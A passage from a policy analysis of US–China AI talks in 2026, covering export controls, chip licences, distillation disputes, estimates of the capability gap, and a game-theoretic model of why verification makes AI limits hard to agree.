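China's third complaint is that the US imposes restrictions in the middle of talks. In May 2018 the US treasury secretary announced that the trade war was "on hold", and nine days later the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. In September 2025, during another round of trade diplomacy, the Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Washington suspended the rule weeks later in exchange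 for a suspension of China's rare-earth controls, Kharon reports. A Chinese official might conclude that the Americans had created the restriction in order to trade it away. Alternatively, Commerce may simply have gone ahead with a rule that the negotiators would have preferred to delay.

### Unwilling or unable?

A government may break a promise because it never meant to keep it, or because it was sincere but could not bind its successors, its own agencies or private companies. Political scientists call the second case a commitment problem. Obama, for example, presumably meant to keep the Iran deal but could not commit Trump to it.

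Some of the renewed Chinese hacking may have been a commitment problem rather than bad faith, because Xi could have given an honest order in 2015 and still not have stopped everyone. FireEye doubted that the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since China's hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. The 2015 wording allowed for this by forbidding only hacking that a government conducted or "knowingly" supported, but it also makes it easy for a government to disown a hacker it secretly pays.

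The Chinese and American political systems make promises unreliable in different ways. Xi faces no election and can more easily make companies comply, but no Chinese court or legislature can hold him to a promise if he changes his mind. An American president has a harder time carrying out a promise, and the next president may drop it. This may be why Americans talk mostly about whether China is sincere, while Chinese experts worry more about whether the United States will be consistent.

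A government can reduce doubts about its sincerity by making a sacrifice, such as delaying a model it could have released. But China still wouldn't know what the next American president would do. Only a law, or an exchange in which neither side gives up much before the other does, would reduce that worry.

### Should the United States talk but sign nothing?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for dialogue without formal limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a binding agreement could fail in two ways and gives a historical example of each.

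A country can leave an agreement openly or cheat on it in secret. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934, and in R Street's account the others had spent years designing their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be vulnerable to both problems, because nobody can measure a model's power the way they could weigh a battleship, and a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one. It would therefore limit talks to crisis channels, voluntary norms and shared concerns, none of which would slow American companies.

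The naval treaty is a weaker example than R Street suggests, because the other powers could largely foresee Japan's exit. Japan had to give two years' notice, so the limits lapsed only at the end of 1936, and it began building its largest battleship in 1937. Until the limits lapsed, the treaty held Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. For much of that time, the US Navy was smaller than the naval treaties allowed because Congress had not paid for more ships. The treaty did put the United States at a disadvantage, since it promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and some Japanese cruisers secretly exceeded their permitted weight.

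The biological weapons case is much more worrying because the convention has no inspection system. But Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the convention did not disarm the United States.

R Street's advice also doesn't address how a voluntary norm can disappoint the side that relies on it, just as a treaty can. In 2015, Obama and Xi announced what Obama called a "common understanding" on hacking, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. It was not a treaty, but the United States still felt cheated when the hacking returned.

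### When have limited agreements worked?

Rivals don't need to trust each other if each would lose more than it gained by breaking a promise. A government has reason to comply when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the harm from the other side's response, is greater than the benefit of cheating. R Street in effect argues that with AI the chance of being caught is tiny and the benefit of cheating is enormous.

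In 2015 the United States had a reasonable chance of detecting Chinese hacking, because hackers left traces on American networks, where private companies could find them without China's permission. It had also threatened sanctions. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs and restrictions for many other reasons too, so China could expect much of the punishment whether or not it hacked anyone, which gave it less reason to comply.

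The trade record fits this reasoning. China usually complied with WTO rulings on published duties and subsidies. Other countries could identify these measures and retaliate against them. Those countries have struggled far more with unpublished instructions, such as those China reportedly gave to state-owned importers of Australian coal. China's shortfall under the 2020 deal was obvious, but Washington was slow to respond. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025) shows that Washington was still investigating in late 2025 whether to impose tariffs over the broken commitments.

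Some AI promises would meet these conditions better than others. If both governments promised that developers would publish safety test results with every new public model, anyone could notice a missing report, and the other government could respond by holding back its own results. A promise not to train a model beyond a certain capability would be much more like the biological weapons ban, because a company could break it in private. R Street's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a limit on training than to a promise to publish test results.

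### Cooperation without trust

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that "strategic mutual trust" on AI is unrealistic for now and that the two countries should cooperate without it. According to Xiao, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Western governments tend to think that rules and openness gradually produce trust, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. This difference makes cooperation hard to start, because neither side will move if one waits for rules and openness and the other waits for trust.

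Xiao proposes aiming for a shared understanding of risk. The two governments would exchange information about accidents and system failures, discuss misuse among technical experts, and agree on basic safety principles for high-risk uses. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao also suggests exercises in which officials practise responding to an AI failure that looks like an attack. The two sides could run these separately and then compare what they learned, so neither would have to reveal its systems.

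Xiao has also proposed voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations that both countries would consider unacceptable and types of infrastructure that neither should target. In 2015 China and the United States both accepted a similar UN norm against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but American officials now accuse China of breaking into such systems. Breaking into a system is not the same as damaging it, so a useful list would have to specify whether a government may enter a power company's network and wait there.

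Some Americans doubt the motives behind such proposals. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, has called China's stated concerns about AI safety performative and said they are meant "to make the Americans look bad". But most of Xiao's suggestions could be useful even if Fedasiuk is right, because they don't require either country to give up a capability by trusting the other's word. They also overlap with what R Street would allow.

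Xiao criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue and Washington for seeking talks while adding restrictions. One of Xiao's simplest suggestions is to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This would be easy to observe and require little sacrifice. Eleven weeks after Xiao published the suggestion, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

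## Can AI safety be discussed apart from export controls?

American and Chinese officials can discuss AI safety without settling their dispute over export controls, and they did so twice in the autumn of 2026. On 25 September the two governments announced the incident channel, less than three weeks after American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day a new American chip rule took effect. But neither meeting produced a promise that would require either side to give up much, so it is less clear that a substantive agreement could survive the same dispute.

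### What can Chinese companies buy or rent?

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. The United States has restricted China's access to the best of these chips since October 2022. The table shows where the rules stood in early December 2026.

| What a Chinese company wants | American rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips | No licences | Some arrive through smuggling |
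| The H200, an older but still powerful chip | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rented computing power in another country | Suppliers of large data centres need a licence | Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get one |
| Rented power for shopping or social media recommendations | Exempt | Companies can carry on |
| Chinese-made AI chips | No ban on buying them, but limits on the tools to make them | More than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025 |

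After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump made an exception to the export controls, saying that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 chip. Washington then cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan but had to pass through the United States for testing, and were subject to a 25 percent tariff there.

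In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

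Bessent blames weak demand. He told CNBC there had been "a paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. But about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. If an H200 sells for around $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would cover some 80,000 chips, which roughly fits those deliveries but not the Hong Kong stockpile. The stockpile estimate may be too high, or Nvidia may not have counted most of it as sales. Still, whoever sent so many chips to Hong Kong very likely expected Chinese buyers to want them.

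Beijing had its own reasons to hold back. According to Fudan University, the stop in the United States for testing raised fears of tampering and hidden "backdoors", and China would in effect accept Washington's authority over its supply chain by paying the tariff. Chinese chipmakers were also growing quickly and would have lost customers to Nvidia.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

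A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. Export law mainly regulates goods, so the Commerce Department could stop a chip from being shipped to Beijing much more easily than it could stop a Beijing company from using the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls this the "cloud loophole". The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would close it.

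The November rule avoids the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

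"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, which is a small installation by the standards of frontier AI. If several data centres are networked to work as one, their totals are added together. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power abroad to run a modest service, but it would struggle to train a leading model there unless its supplier had a licence.

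The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington thinks they are likely to be diverted to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Commerce released the rule only days before Trump met Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, with writing it. Bessent's department therefore helped write a new chip restriction while he was leading the AI talks, and its timing can hardly have surprised him.

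The timing probably had more to do with Washington than with Shenzhen. Dille calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. According to unnamed sources cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled them. But officials could have waited a few more days if the summit had been their main concern.

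### Why can't the two sides agree on an agenda?

China sees the export controls as an attempt to contain it. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry, which now speaks for the AI dialogue, threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If Beijing promised to limit its models while the controls remained, it would accept a second restriction and give up one of its few means of bargaining for relief from the first.

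The US government still treats AI safety as separate from export controls, as it did in Geneva. It also has reason not to trade chips for safety cooperation that would protect China too. If China once got chips in return for safety measures, it might hold back the next measure until it got more.

Both positions make sense, but together they limit the talks to subjects on which neither side has to give anything up, such as a channel for warnings or a general exchange about testing. China has reason to withhold major concessions until the United States eases its export controls, and the United States won't discuss easing them.

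Neither government has fully kept to its position. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 in return for Chinese rare earths, and Reuters describes the H200 licences as an arrangement that the two governments negotiated. So the United States has bargained over export controls, but not in exchange for AI safety. Even the rule about leaving chips off the agenda is uncertain. Fudan University notes that in May Trump first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" in Beijing, and then that they "did come up".

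China asked for relief from export controls and then declined most of the chips on offer. Fudan University argues that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. If that is right, Beijing wants a supply of chips that Washington can't tax, inspect or cut off, which is a much larger concession than a shipment of H200s. No American president is likely to make that concession in exchange for a promise on AI safety.

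### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation makes the dispute harder to settle because it offers a partial way around a shortage of chips. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer can then benefit from the great deal of computing power another company used to build the stronger model, even without access to that model's inner workings.

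The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who has written a book about Google DeepMind, told The Wire China that he wasn't sure it counted as stealing.

The US government is more certain. Before the May summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

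Reuters also found disagreement over how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of them have an interest in the answer, since American officials would rather believe that their chip controls worked and China made progress by other means, and people close to Chinese companies would rather credit the companies' engineers.

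Both accounts could be tested. American companies have begun to hold back some of their strongest models, which gives imitators less to copy. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or so. If Chinese companies keep pace with models they can't query, their own research must explain more of their progress. The effect of withholding models will be hard to separate from that of the November rule, however, because American officials are acting against distillation and rented chips at about the same time.

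### Would tighter controls make China more willing?

Chris McGuire proposes tightening export controls while keeping them out of the talks, an approach he calls "maximum pressure" on China. He would close every route to American technology, including licensed sales, rented chips, smuggling and chipmaking tools. He argues that China won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He estimates that much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. He predicts that China would then fear American models enough to want limits on both countries, and would keep its promises because a stronger United States could detect and punish cheating.

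He discusses two alternatives and reasonably considers both gambles. Washington could give China the chips and hope for good faith, or it could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

McGuire's own plan is also a gamble, because it would increase the fear of falling further behind that he says drives China's AI policy. China might respond by bargaining, but it could also spend more on chips, steal more or cut off rare earths, as it did in the trade fight of 2025. McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement today. He expects superior American models to make detection possible later, but doesn't explain how they would find a secret training run. The deal he has in mind would also place modest limits on American models. The United States would have little reason to accept them if it had a two-year lead, and Trump rejects such limits even with a smaller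 lead.

The November rule is a small test of McGuire's approach, since it closes one of the routes on his list. China protested but the summit still went ahead, which suggests that pressure doesn't automatically end contact. But the outcome doesn't yet support his main claim, because China has not publicly offered any limit in response.

McGuire's argument would be weaker if the American lead grew to 18 months or more and stayed there for a couple of years without China becoming more willing to accept limits. Someone would need to set a period like that in advance, because otherwise every Chinese refusal could be used to argue for still more pressure. His argument would be weaker still if China accepted a limit that hurt its own interests while it was close behind.

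### Could Washington trade chips for safety?

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that Washington should reject such a deal in 2026 "just as it was rejected in 2024". He also thinks a grand bargain to end the wider AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and prefers narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks.

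Singer doesn't explain his reasons in detail, but there are good ones. China could quickly abandon a safety promise and keep using the chips it had received for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales help China build better frontier models and are hard to police. A badly designed trade of chips for safety promises could therefore speed up development of the models it was meant to make safer.

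However, Washington has weakened this argument by approving up to 75,000 H200s for each of about ten companies in return for a tariff, with no published safety condition. If the chips were too dangerous to exchange for a safety promise, the same danger should presumably have ruled out exchanging them for money.

In a more careful trade, the Commerce Department could license a few thousand chips at a time, on condition that the buyer tested its models for biological risks and published the results, and could stop if the buyer stopped publishing. This would reduce the risk of handing over the chips and then being cheated. But Beijing kept most of the H200s out partly because it disliked the conditions already attached, so it would probably resent new ones. Chips may also become less useful for bargaining as Chinese companies make more of their own.

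The idea would look much better if China named a specific safety duty that it would accept in return for a specific change in the controls, which it has not done in public. If China made such a trade, took the chips and then neglected the duty, Singer's objection would be hard to answer. The idea would also look weaker if China accepted the same duty without getting any chips, since the concession would then have been unnecessary.

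### Have the controls failed?

Mallaby supported the chip controls in a January 2023 essay but now thinks they have failed. He told The Wire China in the spring of 2026 that China was only about six months behind despite everything Washington had done. He also said the controls were an "act of aggression" from China's point of view, which is unlikely to help talks between the two countries.

He changed his mind partly because of an eight-day book tour in China. Former Biden officials had led him to expect little interest in AI safety, but Chinese researchers and company staff raised it without being asked. He had about 30 conversations, many of them with the kind of people who attend an author's talk on AI, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party wanted little except to go faster. The trip is decent evidence that some Chinese experts care about safety, but it gives little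 indication of what Xi would sign.

Mallaby's advice is more cautious than his verdict. He wouldn't drop the controls unilaterally, but would consider loosening them in exchange for a deal in which both governments reviewed models before release and stopped companies from publishing the most powerful ones for anyone to download.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that US export controls have blocked progress on international AI safety rules and will continue to do so, because no such rules can work without China. It also warns that a race to powerful AI could tempt either government to attack the other's data centres, or tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made. The essay suggests easing controls on hardware for running already trained models as one way to build confidence.

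Export controls have not prevented all cooperation on AI. They were more than a year old when Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and they remained in place for the nuclear statement in Lima and the incident channel. It is more plausible that they block agreements that require significant concessions, because Washington has never seriously tried lifting them. The H200 licences were a rough test of easing the controls, though the H200 can also train models. The tariff and inspections made the licences look more like a sale than a gesture of trust, and the licences seem to have created little goodwill.

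McGuire and Mallaby disagree less about the facts than about how close China would have come with unlimited chips, which neither can observe. McGuire put the gap at eight months and Mallaby at six. Mallaby fairly reports McGuire's reply that the chip shortage will hurt more as models need more computing power, especially if distillation becomes harder. If the gap widens over the next few years, Mallaby's verdict will look premature. If Washington lifted a major control without conditions and Beijing still refused any limit on its models, that would weaken the Cairo Review's argument too.

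### Keeping the two tracks apart

The remaining option is to continue both the talks and the controls without making either depend on the other. Supporters of this approach would base the controls on the military and commercial danger, rather than tighten them to gain leverage over AI safety as McGuire would, and accept whatever the talks could achieve. Bessent took this approach to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which he said competition would not affect.

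The two governments now more or less discuss AI safety apart from export controls, and this has worked better than the linkage problem might suggest. The New York meeting took place even though the advisory on distillation had come out twelve days earlier. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still met Trump.

However, the tracks partly overlap. The Treasury leads the talks and helped write the November rule, so Chinese officials have little reason to treat the talks and the rule as the work of different people. American export law covers some technical information as well as hardware, so a detailed discussion between testers might itself need a licence. Singer would leave out the most sensitive material, such as methods of getting a model to reveal secrets and specialist knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.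 This would reduce the risk but also keep testers from comparing some of their most useful work.

Timing would be easier to fix. Washington could follow Xiao's suggestion and hold back new restrictions just before a meeting, and Beijing could agree not to cancel an AI meeting because of them. Neither step would resolve the dispute over chips, but each would make it less likely to interrupt the talks.

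One sign that this approach had failed would be China cancelling a session and citing a chip rule, as it has cancelled other talks over Taiwan. A less obvious sign would be a dialogue that met on schedule for several years while Chinese officials, because of the controls, declined every proposal that required a substantial concession. The record since May 2026 is too short to show that pattern, and neither government has yet publicly proposed anything that would require a large enough concession to test for it.

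## Why does each side fear that a concession would help its rival?

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. American officials may fear that one generous concession would erase such a short lead. Chinese officials may fear that an agreement to freeze AI development at current levels would keep China in second place. Both fears are reasonable, and it is hard to write an agreement that addresses both.

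### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful estimate of general ability comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from many students' answers to the same questions. It treated 35 models as the students and tasks from 16 benchmarks as the questions. It then drew a trend line through each country's best public models and measured the time between the lines.

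DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of only two months, because DeepSeek chose different tests. V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train a model for a test they have never seen, and CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so CAISI's figure is probably more reliable.

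The research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found, using the same index, that the best models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap between Chinese and American models. New models come out weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model rarely matches an older American one exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the gap. Comparing a Chinese model with the closest stronger American one makes the gap look too short, and comparing it with the closest weaker one makes the gap look too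 long. The analyst prefers the third method, smooth trend lines, which CAISI used.

The gap looks much smaller in percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent. A 3 percent difference in scores can still represent months of work, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain.

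Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reopened the argument. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best public American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

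K3 did much worse at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models got through 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never took full control of its target, while the leading American models did so on about 20. The testers based K3's overall hacking score on the second test alone, so that score is very uncertain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire estimates that K3 is about six months behind in hacking.

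Even so, the hacking gap seems to have narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports the British institute's finding that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A Chinese model can be nearly level with American models at building websites but well behind at breaking into networks, and the gap in hacking matters more for security talks. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that in July the US government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. The real American lead may therefore be longer than the lead measured from public models.

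### How far behind is China in computing power?

China trails by much more in computing power, though estimates vary widely with what people count.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the cooling equipment visible in the images, company disclosures, and the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips.

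Estimates of chip production show a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. McGuire estimated that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

Broader measures make China look much stronger. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21 percent and the United States' at 46 percent (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, but find that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

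By these broader measures China has nearly half the American capacity, but they include ordinary data centres that handle things like payments and video. Production figures understate China's AI capacity, because they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand on banned American chips.

### Why is no limit neutral?

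If both countries agreed to pause training more capable models for a year, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The United States would still have the better models when the pause ended, and in the meantime it could run many more copies of them.

If the two sides instead agreed on a ceiling just above the best American model, American developers would have to stop almost at once, while Chinese developers could spend the next eight months catching up. A ceiling would therefore favour the follower, whereas a pause would favour the leader. Negotiators could seek a compromise, but they would first have to agree on how large the gap is.

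McGuire makes the case for protecting the American lead in AI. He expects China's use of AI in hacking, military and intelligence operations to become perhaps the largest security threat to the United States and its allies. In his view, as the gap shrinks, China becomes more able to threaten the United States, and Chinese companies take more of the world market. He also worries that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions on a new model if a rival can cheaply copy much of it.

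Some US analysts worry most about a concession on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But Washington has licensed at most a quarter of that number.

Chinese developers have recently had reason to fear falling further behind. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but had to delay it, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes both reports to unnamed people. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront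 Dire Future* describes the same pressures across the industry. If these pressures last, a pause signed in 2027 would preserve a gap that American restrictions had just widened.

Even a safety proposal can look like an attempt to hold China back. Chinese companies let people download their models partly to win users around the world, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to restrict those models as a disguised way to make it less competitive. The United States could also have a real safety reason for such pressure, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

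### What does a simple game show?

A simple game can show how these fears prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. Each government chooses whether to restrain its developers or let them race. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | China restrains | China races |
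|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China do better if both show restraint (3 points each) than if both race (1 point each). But each gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race if there is no way to catch cheating.

Suppose both sides agree to restrain, and each has a probability *q* of detecting cheating. A side that detects cheating also starts to race, which leaves the cheater with 1. A cheater who goes undetected gets 4. On average, a cheater therefore gets 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 4 − 3*q*, while a side that keeps the agreement gets 3. A side gains nothing by cheating when 4 − 3*q* ≤ 3, so *q* must be at least 1/3.

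If the two governments think a lead would be decisive, racing alone might be worth 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 9*q* on average, so the chance of detection, *q*, must be at least 7/9, or about 78 percent, for an agreement to be safe. The threshold rises from one in three solely because the governments place a higher value on a lead.

The game leaves out the possibility that racing harms everyone, including the winner. Suppose that racing alone yields 10 seven times out of ten, but the other three times it ends in a disaster, with a payoff of −10 for the racer. The average payoff falls to 4, and the required *q* returns to 1/3. This helps only if both governments take the disaster seriously, because a government that dismisses it still expects 10 from racing alone.

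Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly. Over many rounds, a government caught cheating would lose 2 points in every later round, because both sides would get 1 instead of 3. A smaller chance of detection might then deter it. But the threat of later losses would mean little to a government that expected its first successful cheat to decide the contest permanently.

Each government also does not know the other's payoffs. If American officials think China would gain 10 by racing alone, they will insist on a 78 percent chance of detection, even if Chinese leaders would put the gain at 4. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States. The game also treats each country as a single player, although private companies build most of the AI models. It leaves out false alarms, which could start a race that neither side wanted.

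### Does the race have a single winner?

The argument that a lead in AI could be decisive depends mainly on AI that can improve itself. If a model can do much of the work of building its successor, a lead of a few months might grow until the follower can't catch up. A country with far better models might also be able to disable its rival's networks. McGuire calls a lead of 18 to 24 months "an eternity in AI development".

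So far, leads have not grown in this way. On Epoch's index, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025, but Chinese companies kept reaching the same level months later. The gap peaked at 14 months and then narrowed. Distillation and downloadable models help followers catch up.

The two countries are also ahead in different things. According to The Next Web, Stanford's index found that the United States had 23 times as much private investment in AI as China, while China filed nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents and installed industrial robots at nine times the American rate. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the American strategy of building frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Price matters to many customers, and a factory that needs only an adequate model may choose a cheaper one over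 the best. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

These facts fit a contest with many prizes better than one with a single winner. But they come from a period when people still did most AI research, so they are a weaker guide to what will happen as AI does more of it. The case that a lead could be decisive would be much stronger if the American lead began to grow steadily because American models were speeding up research. That cause would be hard to identify now, because the new limits on chips and distillation could also widen the gap. The belief that a lead could be decisive makes agreement harder whether or not it is true.

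### Why not simply let the other side look?

In the game, two governments could overcome any temptation to cheat by raising *q* high enough. The obvious way to raise it is to let the other side inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why governments seldom do this, even though an arms race costs both sides money that an agreement would save.

Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why rivals fail to reach deals, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. In their mathematical model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

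Real inspections reveal more than that. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal must therefore be open enough that cheating would probably be discovered, but not so open that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In the game, suppose a deal needs a *q* of at least 7/9, but any inspection that raised *q* above 1/2 would expose secrets worth exploiting. No amount of openness would then satisfy both governments.

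Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Without full inspections, other countries could not be sure that the weapons were gone, and that uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion.

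Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak some of those forces were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian products, or close to other secrets, so they expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Frontier models share several of these features. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that governments don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses. This is a serious difficulty for AI, which both countries want to use throughout their economies.

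The theory applies only when both governments want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in arms control generally, two sides must be open to a deal before it matters whether anyone can enforce it. Coe and Vaynman also think domestic opposition to arms control arises largely because inspections are too weak to satisfy hawks. That explanation fits AI less well, because Trump seems to oppose limits on American developers regardless of what inspectors could see in China.

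### What could the talks themselves give away?

The same trade-off can arise before there is an agreement to inspect, because officials have to describe a danger before they can limit it. For example, the hacking test from Trump's June order is classified, but the table lists what an American negotiator might plausibly give away by proposing it as a shared limit.

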